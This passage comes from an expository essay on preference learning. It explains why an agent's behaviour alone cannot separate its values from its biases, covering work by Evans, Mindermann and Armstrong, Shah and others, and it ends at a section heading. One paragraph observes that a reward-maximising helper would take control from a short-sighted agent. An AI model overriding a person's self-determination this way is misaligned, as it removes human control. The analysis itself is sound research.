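| Sophisticated discounter | 16% | 100% | 16% | 13% |
| Agent that chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% | 20% |

The last column assumes the three were equally likely beforehand. A consistent agent with the same payoffs would almost never stop at D2, and one that simply preferred donuts would have saved a step by going to D1. The naive discounter is the best explanation, but two choices are too few to rule out randomness.

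Evans and colleagues got a similar result from the full model in the first of their three examples. Given Alice's path, and assuming she knew the town, the procedure inferred that she was either naive or very noisy. If she was naive, she had to like the café more than donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist D2. With the payoffs above and no noise, the café's later payoff must be above 17.5 for Alice to pass up D1 and below 33.3 for her to give in at D2.

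Their second example uses Beth's path, but the noodle shop is closed and the agent isn't assumed to know this. Noise or the avoidance of temptation could still explain her path, but now she may also have been going for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The procedure can keep all three explanations, and its output shows how the unknowns depend on each other. Beth's path suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but it contains no information about her taste for noodles if she believed it was closed. Her taste for the café is similarly tied to her discount rate, because if she liked the café enough, she could have walked past the donuts without giving in and wouldn't have needed a detour.

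In the third example, an agent eats donuts in two episodes out of three and goes to the café in the other, taking Beth's roundabout route. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. This is the most striking of the three results because it goes against the majority of the agent's choices. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts instead, but it has to treat the café visit as noise and so makes vague predictions about future choices. The full model's conclusion is weak and depends on the prior. The probability would be higher if the prior made high noise less likely.

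The model's short list of agent types also matters. If the model allowed every possible planner, an agent's behavior would not determine its preferences, as Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### People as the standard of comparison

Evans and colleagues evaluated these inferences by comparing them with people's. They took human judgement as a "gold standard" because algorithms for learning preferences were still so primitive, Kumar (2016) explains in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work. They limited this assumption to simple, everyday situations, where people have plenty of practice at guessing what others want.

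In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's, after two earlier episodes in which the agent had gone to the café. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above the ideas that the agent wanted variety, a long walk or just a donut.

The second experiment left out the earlier episodes and didn't assume that the agent knew the town. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted these explanations into categories that corresponded to settings of the model. For instance, "he thought the noodle shop was open" became a probability above 0.85 that it was open. The three most plausible properties for each path were the same for people and the model, and both now ranked false beliefs and plain preferences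 above time inconsistency. Time inconsistency ranked lower in the model because a naive or sophisticated agent takes these paths only if its utilities fall in a narrow range, like the one from 17.5 to 33.3 above.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut visits, and 54% inferred that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model's 59%. But they give a margin of 7 percentage points either way, so the range includes an even split. If each person gave a single answer, a 95% margin would be about twice as wide. The result shows that many people don't simply count choices, but it can't show that most of them reason as the model does.

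The larger problem is that none of this is a recovery test. The paths were illustrations, so there was no fact about what Alice wanted. Agreement with human judges shows that the model captures how people interpret behaviour, but people might share a mistaken interpretation. The judges also knew what donuts and vegetables are, and may have relied more on common ideas about temptation and healthy eating than on the path. Naming the restaurants A and B would have tested this. Evans and colleagues list alternatives to human judgement and more realistic settings as the two priorities for further work.

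### Why the obvious recovery test is easy

A tester could still run a recovery test on agents drawn at random from the model itself. As in parameter recovery, a pass would show only that the procedure works in the best case. The procedure correctly assumes that the discount curve is exactly hyperbolic, that the noise is softmax, and that the agent is one of three types, so the correct answer is certain to be among its hypotheses.

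Some of the success would be automatic. If the tester draws agents from the same prior that the procedure uses, the procedure's probabilities will be right on average. Among all the runs in which it gives a 59% chance that the agent prefers the café, the agent will prefer it in 59%. This follows from Bayes' rule and would hold even if the model resembled no human being.

A harder test would use an agent that the model can't represent. One explanation that people rated in the first experiment was that the walker wanted variety, and the model has no parameter for that. Suppose the tester builds an agent that likes both restaurants and gets bored with whichever it visited last. After two visits to the café, it starts to go there again out of habit, then changes its mind and stops for a donut. The procedure would probably report that the agent wants the café but can't resist donuts. A system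 that acted on this report would steer the agent away from the donut it wanted.

Shah and colleagues later included naive and sophisticated agents in their recovery tests.

### Agents that plan with limited resources

In *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), a companion workshop paper, Evans and Goodman added agents who plan suboptimally in other ways. They compared what an observer infers when it assumes optimal planning with what it infers when it allows for bias. The model that allowed for bias included optimal planning as a special case, so the observer did not have to know in advance that the agent was biased.

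In one scenario about procrastination, a friend would like comments on a paper due in eight days. You can promise to help and then do the work on any later day. The work has a utility of −1, each day of waiting after the promise has a tiny negative utility, and once you have finished you gain R for every day that remains. The observer has to infer R after seeing you promise on the first day and then do nothing for a week.

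A naive hyperbolic discounter can behave like this while caring a good deal about the friend. With k = 1, work put off until tomorrow feels half as bad today, so delaying saves 0.5. Delaying also gives up tomorrow's R, which feels like R/2 today. Ignoring the tiny penalty for waiting, the agent therefore delays whenever R is below 1. If R is also above 0.5, every day it sincerely plans to do the work tomorrow. An optimal agent that promised at the start would have time for six days of benefit, so it would do the work for any R above about 1/6. An observer that assumes optimal planning will therefore infer from the idle week that R is very low, when it could be several times higher.

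Evans and Goodman found that both models inferred a low value for helping, but the model that assumed optimality inferred a lower value than the one that allowed for discounting. It also had to infer a lot of noise, because an optimal agent has no reason to make a promise it won't keep.

In another scenario, a hiker named John chooses between a short peak and a more spectacular tall one that carries a small known risk of disaster. He estimates how good each climb would be by imagining it a limited number of times. If the risk is 1% and he imagines the climb ten times, he pictures no accident 90% of the time, and so picks the tall peak. An observer who assumes he weighed the risk exactly must conclude that the better view matters to him at least a hundredth as much as avoiding the disaster. This estimate grows without limit as the disaster gets worse, even though John usually never considered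 the disaster. Kumar reports that, in general, assuming optimality in scenarios like these can lead to arbitrarily bad errors.

The remaining agents are short-sighted. A myopic agent ignores rewards and costs beyond a certain number of steps. Another type counts all its rewards but ignores the value of anything it would learn after a certain time. Such an agent may keep going back to a familiar restaurant because it sees little point in trying a new one, and an observer that assumes full foresight could mistake this for a strong preference for the restaurant. As with Alice and Beth, these comparisons show how much the inferred preferences depend on the planner the observer assumes. They don't measure how often the broader model recovers utilities that a tester specified.

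### Inferring what an agent fails to notice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) ran recovery tests in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, but they recovered biases and took the reward as known. Their agents are drivers who plan perfectly with an incomplete picture of the road. Before setting off, each driver chooses a set of objects to notice, then follows the policy that would be best if no other objects existed.

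The driver is more likely to choose a set C of objects if planning with it works well in the real environment, if it is small, and if it fits the driver's habits of attention:

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢnᵢ).

V(C) is the true expected return from planning with C, and |C| is the number of objects in C, so each object noticed subtracts one point. The term nᵢ counts the objects of type i in C, and λᵢ is the driver's bias towards noticing that type (or ignoring it, if λᵢ is negative). The procedure searches for the values of λ that make the observed driving most probable.

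Banerjee and colleagues first used a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the run. On ice, the car slides sideways with probability 0.4. Suppose half of the slides from one patch hit a parked car. The driver then misses the goal as well as taking the penalty, so the expected loss from crossing the patch is 0.2 × 200 = 40. A driver with a bias of −10 against noticing ice would still notice this patch, but a driver with a bias of −100 would ignore it. If the patch has a cone beside it instead, the expected loss is only 2, and a bias of −10 is enough to make the driver ignore it. In Banerjee and colleagues' example, a driver with the weaker bias crosses one patch and avoids another, while a driver with the stronger bias crosses both.

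For the recovery test, they simulated 1,000 drivers with biases drawn at random between −50 and 50 and recorded 125 runs of each across 25 layouts. The procedure accurately recovered a wide range of biases about ice and cones. It did much worse on parked cars, even though it inverted the same model that had produced the data. A driver who fails to see a parked car in the way can lose about 200 points, so a bias of 50 in either direction seldom changes what the driver notices. If a bias doesn't affect behaviour, recording more runs in the same layouts won't help the tester infer it. The same bias could still matter on another road, where collisions carried a smaller penalty. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses this difficulty by choosing the environments that are most informative about the limits on an agent's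 planning.

Banerjee and colleagues also applied a standard inverse-reinforcement-learning method to 100 runs by a driver who tended to ignore ice. The method assumes that the driver sees everything. To make its task easier, they supplied the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and choose its own noise levels and discount rate. The best fit was still poor. The real driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed only the first, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. This shows that adjusting the reward function can't always reproduce the effects of a bias, at least when the method can adjust it only in a few specified ways.

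The last experiment used a driving simulator with ten traffic scenes from real recordings. The biases concerned how other vehicles were moving, such as whether they were heading towards the driver. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers and gave the procedure 80 short runs of each, equal to 12 minutes of driving. It recovered all three biases reliably, though shorter recordings gave larger errors. Although the traffic was recorded from human drivers, the procedure had to explain only the simulated drivers' behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues list tests on human behaviour as future work, along with inferring rewards and attentional biases together.

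## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

Evans, Banerjee and their colleagues gave their procedures a short list of possible mistakes to choose from. Ideally, a procedure would need no list and would infer from a person's behaviour both what they want and how they go wrong. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, a more surprising and more disputed claim.

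### One policy, many explanations

The observer in the proof knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, so it can predict every action and has nothing left to learn by watching. Its remaining task is to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if the planner turns R into π, written p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof uses a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. The agent's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Such results are called *no-free-lunch theorems* because they show that no method can succeed without assumptions.

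Consider again the corridor agent that values the café at 4 and the library at 10 but looks only two steps ahead. It steps left from its starting square, next to the café, and right from the two squares nearer the library. All of these pairs produce that policy:

| Planner | Reward function | True return from maximising this reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Looks two steps ahead and picks the best option | Café 4, library 10 | 8.1 |
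| Looks two steps ahead and picks the worst option | Café −4, library −10 | 0 |
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything from 0 to 8.1 |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the observed agent does, 0 for anything else | 4 |

The tester built the pair in the top row. The planner in the pair below it minimises the negative of the true reward, and a helper who maximised that negative reward would pace between the empty squares forever to avoid both buildings. The bottom pair describes an agent that wants only to do what it does, so a helper would copy it and go for coffee. Mindermann and Armstrong call the bottom pair degenerate, along with the planner that ignores rewards and the version of the bottom pair with both signs reversed.

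Some wrong pairs of planner and values look plausible. A flawless planner that values the library at 4.5 follows the same policy as the simulated agent, and so does one that values it at 10 but discounts by 0.6 per step instead of 0.9.

Ng and Russell showed that many reward functions fit the same policy, but they assumed that the agent plans optimally. Under that assumption, an observer can rule out some of these reward functions by watching the agent in other environments. This may not help if the planner is also unknown, because a planner that ignores rewards can follow the observed policy in every environment.

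Mindermann and Armstrong see this problem as a case of David Hume's argument that a description of what is cannot tell us what ought to be without a further assumption. The problem also arises in Bayes' rule, because the probability of some behaviour given a reward function cannot be calculated until someone supplies a probability for each planner.

### How much a wrong answer can cost

Suppose a system has to act for someone and knows only the bounds of their reward function. Whatever policy it chooses, there is some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

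This follows from the definition of regret, which under R is the best possible return minus the policy's return. Under −R, the best policy is the one that was worst under R, so the regret is the policy's return minus the worst possible return, both measured under R. The two regrets add up to the best return minus the worst, which is the largest regret possible under R. At least one of them must therefore be at least half of that. In the corridor, going for coffee has a regret of 4.1 if the rewards are 4 and 10, and of 4 if they are −4 and −10, for a total of 8.1.

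This is a worst case. Almost nobody would believe that a person who behaves normally is trying to make their own life as bad as possible, but we rule that out using assumptions about people that the theorem doesn't include.

The choice of pair also decides what counts as manipulation. Mindermann and Armstrong define an action as overriding someone's reward function when it leads them to behave in ways that have high regret by that function. Suppose an advert makes people buy a drink. They may still be rational and now want the drink, or their values may be unchanged and the advert has overridden them. Their behaviour is compatible with both accounts.

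Even a helper that knew the correct pair would take control from the short-sighted corridor agent if it only maximised the agent's reward. The agent collects 4 on its own but would get 8.1 with the helper in control. The formalism has no term for self-determination that would count against taking control.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

An obvious remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A preference for simplicity is the usual way round a no-free-lunch theorem, and the degenerate pairs look contrived. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity as Ku does, by Kolmogorov complexity, written K: the shorter the program, the simpler the pair. The argument goes like this:

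1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and this takes one short instruction. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant, for any compatible pair.
2. Given the policy, it takes only a few more symbols to write down a planner that always follows it, or a reward function that gives 1 for following it. So the complexity of each degenerate pair is at most K(π) plus a small constant.
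3. Each degenerate pair therefore exceeds the simplest compatible pair by at most a constant c.

The constant c depends on the programming language but not on how complicated the agent is. A similar bound covers the reversed pair, because reversing both signs takes a fixed number of symbols and doing it again restores the original. K(−p, −R) and K(p, R) therefore differ by at most c, so simplicity alone gives almost no reason to prefer a person's reward function to its exact opposite.

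Both bounds assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which these operations have short encodings. Someone could design a language that encodes the true pair as a single 0 and gives every other pair a very long encoding, but they would need to know the true pair first.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Mindermann and Armstrong show that counting running time as well as program length doesn't rule out the planner that ignores rewards. It doesn't rule out the other two degenerate pairs either, if planners can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't help, since a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one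 could then use one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest, choosing the split so that the two complexities match.

So far this shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any other pair that fits, but not that they are simpler than the true pair. To support that further claim, Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

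Their main reason is that such a pair has to specify so much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to quantify biases like this in every situation. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail because they imply either no mistakes or the same mistake at every step. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals, and with the order of the questions, so a particular judgement seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

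### Could the true pair be the simplest after all?

One critic accepts the bounds but not the conjecture. The critic argues that these reasons show that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy. That program might apply the person's true planner to their true reward function. Every degenerate pair has to include the policy, so it would then contain this program plus a few more symbols, and the true pair would be the simplest. The bounds allow this possibility.

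The best answer to the critic is that a program for the person's true planner and reward also determines how large their mistakes are in each situation. If those mistakes can't be calculated simply from the policy, the program must be longer than one for the policy alone. This reasoning is sound, but the critic's hypothesis is that the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward, and neither side has a proof.

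Whether the critic is right probably depends on the agent. In the single corridor, the policy is just "left, right, right", which is much shorter than any description of a planner and two rewards, so the hypothesis is false. If the same agent acted in every possible layout of a large board, a list of its moves would be enormous, and the shortest program might well be "look two steps ahead, café 4, library 10". Synthetic agents are a favourable case for Occam's razor because the tester generated their behaviour from a compact planner and reward function. People weren't made that way, and a brain may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to either part. If so, success with a synthetic agent would be a poor guide to success with people.

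The critic also objects that the argument proves too much, since it would also apply to physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that exactly this history happens. Physicists don't take that explanation seriously, seemingly because they prefer simpler laws.

Rival physical theories, however, usually predict different results for some experiment. The policy here already includes what the agent would do in every situation, so the competing pairs all make the same predictions. They differ in what they imply a helper should do. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it, whereas the "preference stance" aims to find out what people want so that someone can satisfy it.

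The critic's hypothesis doesn't fully deal with the reversed pair either. If the shortest program for the policy maximises R, a program that minimises −R may need a few extra symbols for the minus signs. But an engineer who thinks in costs would write the same agent as a minimiser from the start, and that version would be shorter in a language built for such engineers. Simplicity can't determine whether a number inthe program is a reward or a cost, so someone has to stipulate that agents try to get more of it.

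### Unlimited data and computing power

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano considers a common plan in which an AI system observes what the user says and does, infers what the user wants, and tries to bring it about. In the "easy" version of the problem, the system has unlimited computing power and data about the user's behaviour. He claims this version is still hard because the system has to find a policy better than the one it is learning from.

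With complete data, a system could imitate the short-sighted corridor agent perfectly, including by going for coffee. To do better than the agent, the system has to know that going for coffee is a mistake. It could know this from a correct model of the agent's mistakes, but by the no-free-lunch theorem it can't derive such a model from the data alone. A larger dataset would improve the imitation without helping the system identify the mistakes.

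If a procedure fails on 1,000 demonstrations, giving it 100,000 will help if the procedure was uncertain about the policy, but not if it attributed the policy to the wrong planner.

### Looking inside the agent

The theorem concerns behaviour, so one reply is to look at how the agent produces it. Mindermann and Armstrong give an example in which this seems to help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet and ending the hand. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

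Suppose we can read Alice's algorithm. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. The action is the same, but clearly the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob to win.

A reader can tell that one Alice is trying to win and the other to lose only because the variables have helpful names, which show that a certain number stands for the chance of winning. Brain states don't come with names, which is why Ku needs an implementation function to translate them. Steven Byrnes raised this point in a question to Armstrong, guessing that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without a function that takes the model and returns the beliefs, preferences and biases.

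Internal data do exclude some of the wrong pairs. Suppose a quantity inside the corridor agent is 10, and forcing it down to 3 makes the agent turn left on a square where it used to turn right. This effect is hard to explain if the agent ignores all rewards. It is easy to explain under the reversed account, where the 10 stands for −10.

### What economists assume

Economists have worked on a version of this problem, called *dynamic discrete choice*, since the 1980s. They infer people's preferences from a series of choices, each of which affects the later ones, and use those preferences to predict the effects of policies nobody has tried. One group estimated the preferences of Danish car buyers to predict what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars and taxed fuel more.

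*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the standard economic model and a leading method of inverse reinforcement learning have almost the same mathematics. Both give the Boltzmann rule, but the randomness means something different in each. In the economic model, each option has an extra value that varies between occasions and that only the chooser can see. When the corridor agent that heads for the library 98% of the time goes for coffee instead, an economist infers that coffee was worth more to it that day, while someone who treats the randomness as error infers a mistake. These two observers will disagree about whether to stop the agent, and more data won't settle which is right.

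Even with perfect data and a rational agent, choices reveal only differences in value. The agent chooses the library about 60 times as often as the café because their values, 8.1 and 4, differ by 4.1, the natural logarithm of 60. Values of 108.1 and 104 would produce the same odds. More generally, each state has one reward per action, but the choice probabilities in that state must add up to one, so they contain one fewer independent number.

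The usual solution is to assume that the reward for one "anchor" action in each state is already known. In a study of people reading serial fiction, the anchor was giving up on the story, which the researchers valued at zero. If the discount factor and the agent's beliefs are also known, the remaining rewards can be calculated from the agent's choices. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but the inferred rewards are wrong, and predictions about new conditions may be wrong too.

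They illustrate the danger with the reward function r(s, a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Anyone can write this function down without doing any inference. An agent with these rewards gains nothing by planning, because in their model every state is then worth log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0. It therefore chooses according to the immediate rewards and reproduces π exactly, which makes it the noisy counterpart of the agent that wants only to do what it does.

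Discount factors raise the same problem. Economists often assume one, though Rawat and Rust report a proof by Abbring and Daljord that choices can reveal it if the agent's beliefs are correct and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions. The corridor example shows how a restriction can make this possible. If coffee and the library are worth the same in corridors of every length, and β is 1, each extra square lowers the log-odds of choosing the library, from 4.1 to 3.29 and then to 2.56. The drops are 0.81 and 0.73, and the ratio of the second to the first is 0.9, which is the discount factor.

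Rawat and Rust's model discounts rewards by the same factor at every step, so it has no parameter for present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. Behaviour in one environment can't reveal this bias without restrictions on the rewards. With the logarithmic reward function, an agent without the bias would follow any given policy that gives every action some chance, including a present-biased agent's policy.

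Under the restriction used above, varying the corridor's length would reveal the difference. A naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 2 would value the library at 2, 1.43, 1.11 and 0.91 as the corridor got longer. The second drop would be 0.56 times the first, and the third would be 0.64 times the second, whereas with a constant discount factor this ratio would stay the same. The tester would still have to decide whether to call the hyperbolic discounting a bias.

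Economists usually also assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct, which helps them infer people's goals from their behaviour. When the goal is obvious, they can instead assume the goal and infer the beliefs. A study of professional tennis assumed that servers want to win the game, inferred what they believed about each type of serve, and concluded that those beliefs were distorted.

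Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines its rewards up to an added constant. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the proof assumes a known type of planner. A rational agent has to change its behaviour when its environment changes, and how it changes is evidence about its rewards. If the planner could be anything, the change might reflect the planner instead of the rewards. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work extends these methods to people with limited rationality.

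### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to produce these judgements, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share further assumptions, which they call *normative assumptions*, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a small number will be enough, with data supplying the rest. One candidate they find promising is to start with a nearly rational planner and let it adapt to the behaviour, as Shah and colleagues do.

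A useful assumption has to exclude bad pairs in bulk. Banning only the known degenerate pairs would take very little information, but mixtures of them would remain, and banning the mixtures would still leave other contrived pairs. Someone who excluded every bad pair individually would, in effect, have specified the right one by hand.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a way to learn goals from people who may have false beliefs, by asking them to choose between short clips of a robot's behaviour. In one example, the robot should reach a treasure quickly. In clip A, it takes one step and ends at the left edge of the board. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the treasure. Someone who wrongly thinks that the left edge connects to the right may prefer A. A system that assumed this person understood the board would infer that they attach a large reward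 to the left edge.

Their method scores a clip by r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T), where V is the person's estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow from the last state. The mistake about the edge goes into V and leaves the reward function r correct. They prove that this works in general, given two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences among complete futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it.

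The second axiom is a normative assumption that people can be wrong about the world but not about which clip serves their goals. Someone who chose clips impatiently, against their preferences among complete futures, would violate it, and the method could then misclassify the impatience as a goal. Because the axiom is stated explicitly, a tester can build an agent that violates it.

MetaEthical.AI makes normative assumptions when it requires the interpretation of a brain to be ambitious and to treat the brain as probabilistically coherent and instrumentally rational. Its compression criterion is Occam's razor, which by itself would leave the ambiguity in place. Requiring instrumental rationality rules out the reversed agent, but an agent that wants only to do what it does meets that requirement perfectly. To exclude that agent, Ku has to rely on ambition and on the match with the brain's causal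 structure.

### Two testers and one policy

Suppose one tester builds the short-sighted agent with a library worth 10, and another builds the flawless planner with a library worth 4.5. Both agents follow the same policy in the original corridor, so a procedure that uses only behaviour there receives identical data. If it always returns the same single answer for the same data, it must fail at least one of the tests. Passing the first test would show only that its assumptions about planners match that tester's choice, not that short-sightedness is generally the right explanation for such behaviour.

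In this case more data would help, because the two planners behave differently in other corridors. But no amount of behaviour would distinguish a short-sighted agent from one built to ignore its reward table and copy the short-sighted agent everywhere. A tester can use such pairs to find out which explanation a procedure returns by default. If the procedure returns several answers with probabilities, the test should check that both explanations are among them.

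A procedure that reads causal models could pass on both agents in a pair like this, because they differ internally. This is a good reason to test such procedures on complete models instead of behaviour. The exception is an agent and its reversed twin. A tester could write one program, label a number inside it "reward" and the process that uses it "maximise", then relabel them "negative reward" and "minimise". The two versions have the same causal structure, so once the tester removes the labels to hide the ground truth, they are identical, and only the tester's notes record which values each was meant to have.

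## Learning the bias and the reward together in gridworlds

By the no-free-lunch theorem, a procedure that learns both an agent's planner and its reward needs an assumption that can't be learned from behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried to find out how little they could assume. Their 2019 experiment is the fullest early recovery test of a procedure that has to learn the bias. A newer method now scores higher on the same kind of boards, but the experiment still clearly shows that a procedure can predict an agent well and get its values wrong.

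In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he had started from the idea that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so people would need to give it the right one. Learning that function from human behaviour would require knowing the kinds of mistakes people make, and he doubted that anyone could write them all down. He wanted to see whether a neural network could learn them instead.

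### Twelve demonstrators

Each random 14-by-14 board had seven rewards, which could be negative. Each of the 8,000 demonstrations was a complete policy for one board, so it specified what the agent would do on every square.

Shah and colleagues built six agents to give the demonstrations:

| Demonstrator | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Maximises expected reward |
| Naive | Discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee its change of mind |
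| Sophisticated | Discounts hyperbolically and plans around the change |
| Myopic | Ignores everything beyond a short horizon |
| Overconfident | Overestimates the chance that a move goes where it should |
| Underconfident | Underestimates that chance |

For example, the overconfident agent took the short way past a patch of penalties because it underestimated the risk of slipping into them, while the underconfident agent made a long detour. Each of the six agents came in two versions, one that always took the move it rated best and one that chose by the Boltzmann rule, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

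### A network built like a planning algorithm

All the demonstrators plan with some version of *value iteration*, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy. It gives every square a value and improves the values in rounds. In each round, the new value of square s is

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the values on the right come from the previous round. In the corridor, with every value starting at zero, the rounds go like this:

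| Round | Starting square, next to the café | Middle square | Square next to the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

An agent that stopped after two rounds would go for coffee, because the library doesn't affect the starting square until the third round. Stopping early therefore makes the planner myopic, and using the wrong T makes it overconfident or underconfident.

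A *value iteration network* is a neural network with the same structure. One layer adds up the values of neighbouring squares, using adjustable weights in place of T. The next layer takes the maximum over the possible moves. Repeating the two layers gives further rounds. The network takes in a board's walls and rewards and outputs a policy. With different weights, it can approximate many planners, including biased ones. Shah and colleagues used ten rounds. Each round extends a reward's effect by about one square, so the network's planning horizon was a little short for a board this size. Shah told Filan that he thought it was too short for exact optimal planning.

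Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly making small changes that bring its policy closer to the demonstrator's. It can change only the weights to learn a planner, only the rewards to infer what an agent with that planner wants, or both at once.

### Known rewards or a nearly optimal start

Shah and colleagues proposed two procedures, and both assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way on every board. They implemented this assumption by using one network for all the boards and penalising large weights. Shah admitted to Filan that he couldn't give the assumption a formal meaning, since "do this on the first board and that on the second" is technically a single planner too. In effect, the assumption requires the planner to be fairly simple. A planner that minimises the negative of the reward is also simple, so each procedure needs something more.

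Algorithm 1 receives the true rewards for 7,000 of the boards. It trains the planner on those, freezes it, and infers the rewards on the other 1,000. Training on known rewards rules out a reversed planner, which would walk away from rewards that the demonstrator walks towards. Filan suggested using lottery tickets to get known rewards from people. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, whatever someone thinks of money, because they double the chance of the same prize. This works only if people weigh probabilities correctly, which is one of the things in question.

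Algorithm 2 receives no rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It simulates 7,000 policies of an optimal agent and trains the network to imitate them. Starting from this network, it infers rewards for all 8,000 boards, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. The hope is that gradient descent will settle on a slightly biased planner near the starting point rather than the reversed one. How far the planner moves from there depends on incidental settings, such as training length. Filan proposed directly penalising the distance from the optimal planner's weights, and Shah agreed that this seemed better.

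For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either an optimal agent or a Boltzmann-rational one, the two kinds usually assumed in inverse reinforcement learning. They then froze the network and used it to infer rewards. Because every method used the same imperfect network, any difference in the scores came from the assumption about the planner.

### What the procedures recovered

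The scores are percentages of the maximum true reward. The first column of figures gives the published averages, and the other two split them by whether the demonstrator chose with Boltzmann noise:

| Method | All twelve demonstrators | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 89.5 | 87 | 92 |
| Algorithm 2 (nearly optimal start) | 86.4 | 87 | 86 |
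| Assumed Boltzmann | 79.7 | 75 | 85 |
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 | 87 | 47 |

On average, learning the planner beat both assumptions, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But when the demonstrators chose without noise, assuming an optimal agent did just as well as learning the planner, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that a biased agent often still ends up on the best square, and anyone who knows where that square is can collect nearly all the reward. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the highest reward.

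Most of the advantage therefore came from handling noise. The best evidence that learning a bias helps comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. Algorithm 1 recovered 98.5% from the naive one and 98.8% from the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann assumption. Algorithm 2 recovered only 75.8% and 77.0%, so the known rewards made the difference here. Overall, known rewards helped less than Shah had expected, and Algorithm 2 did better than Algorithm 1 on six of the twelve demonstrators. He and his colleagues attributed this to Algorithm 2's starting point, which was nearly right for most of the demonstrators.

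### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues also measured how much reward they lost by using a neural network as the planner. They replaced the network with exact value iteration, softened slightly so that gradient descent could work through it. Instead of the maximum of several values, the softened version takes the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which for 4 and 8.1 is 8.12. This planner recovered 98.1% from the optimal demonstrator, about ten percentage points more than either learning procedure. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy lost more reward than learning the bias gained.

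The exact planner recovered 96% on average from the demonstrators without noise, but only 8.7% from the optimal agent's Boltzmann version. That is almost the same as the 8.5% recovered by the network that assumed an optimal agent. A method that assumes the agent makes no mistakes treats stray steps as evidence of what the agent wants, and more accurate calculation doesn't correct this. Across all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, well below both learning procedures. An exact planner designed for these noisy choices might have done better, but the published results don't include one. For no obvious reason, the exact planner still recovered 92.1% from the noisy underconfident agent.

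### The best predictor recovered almost no reward

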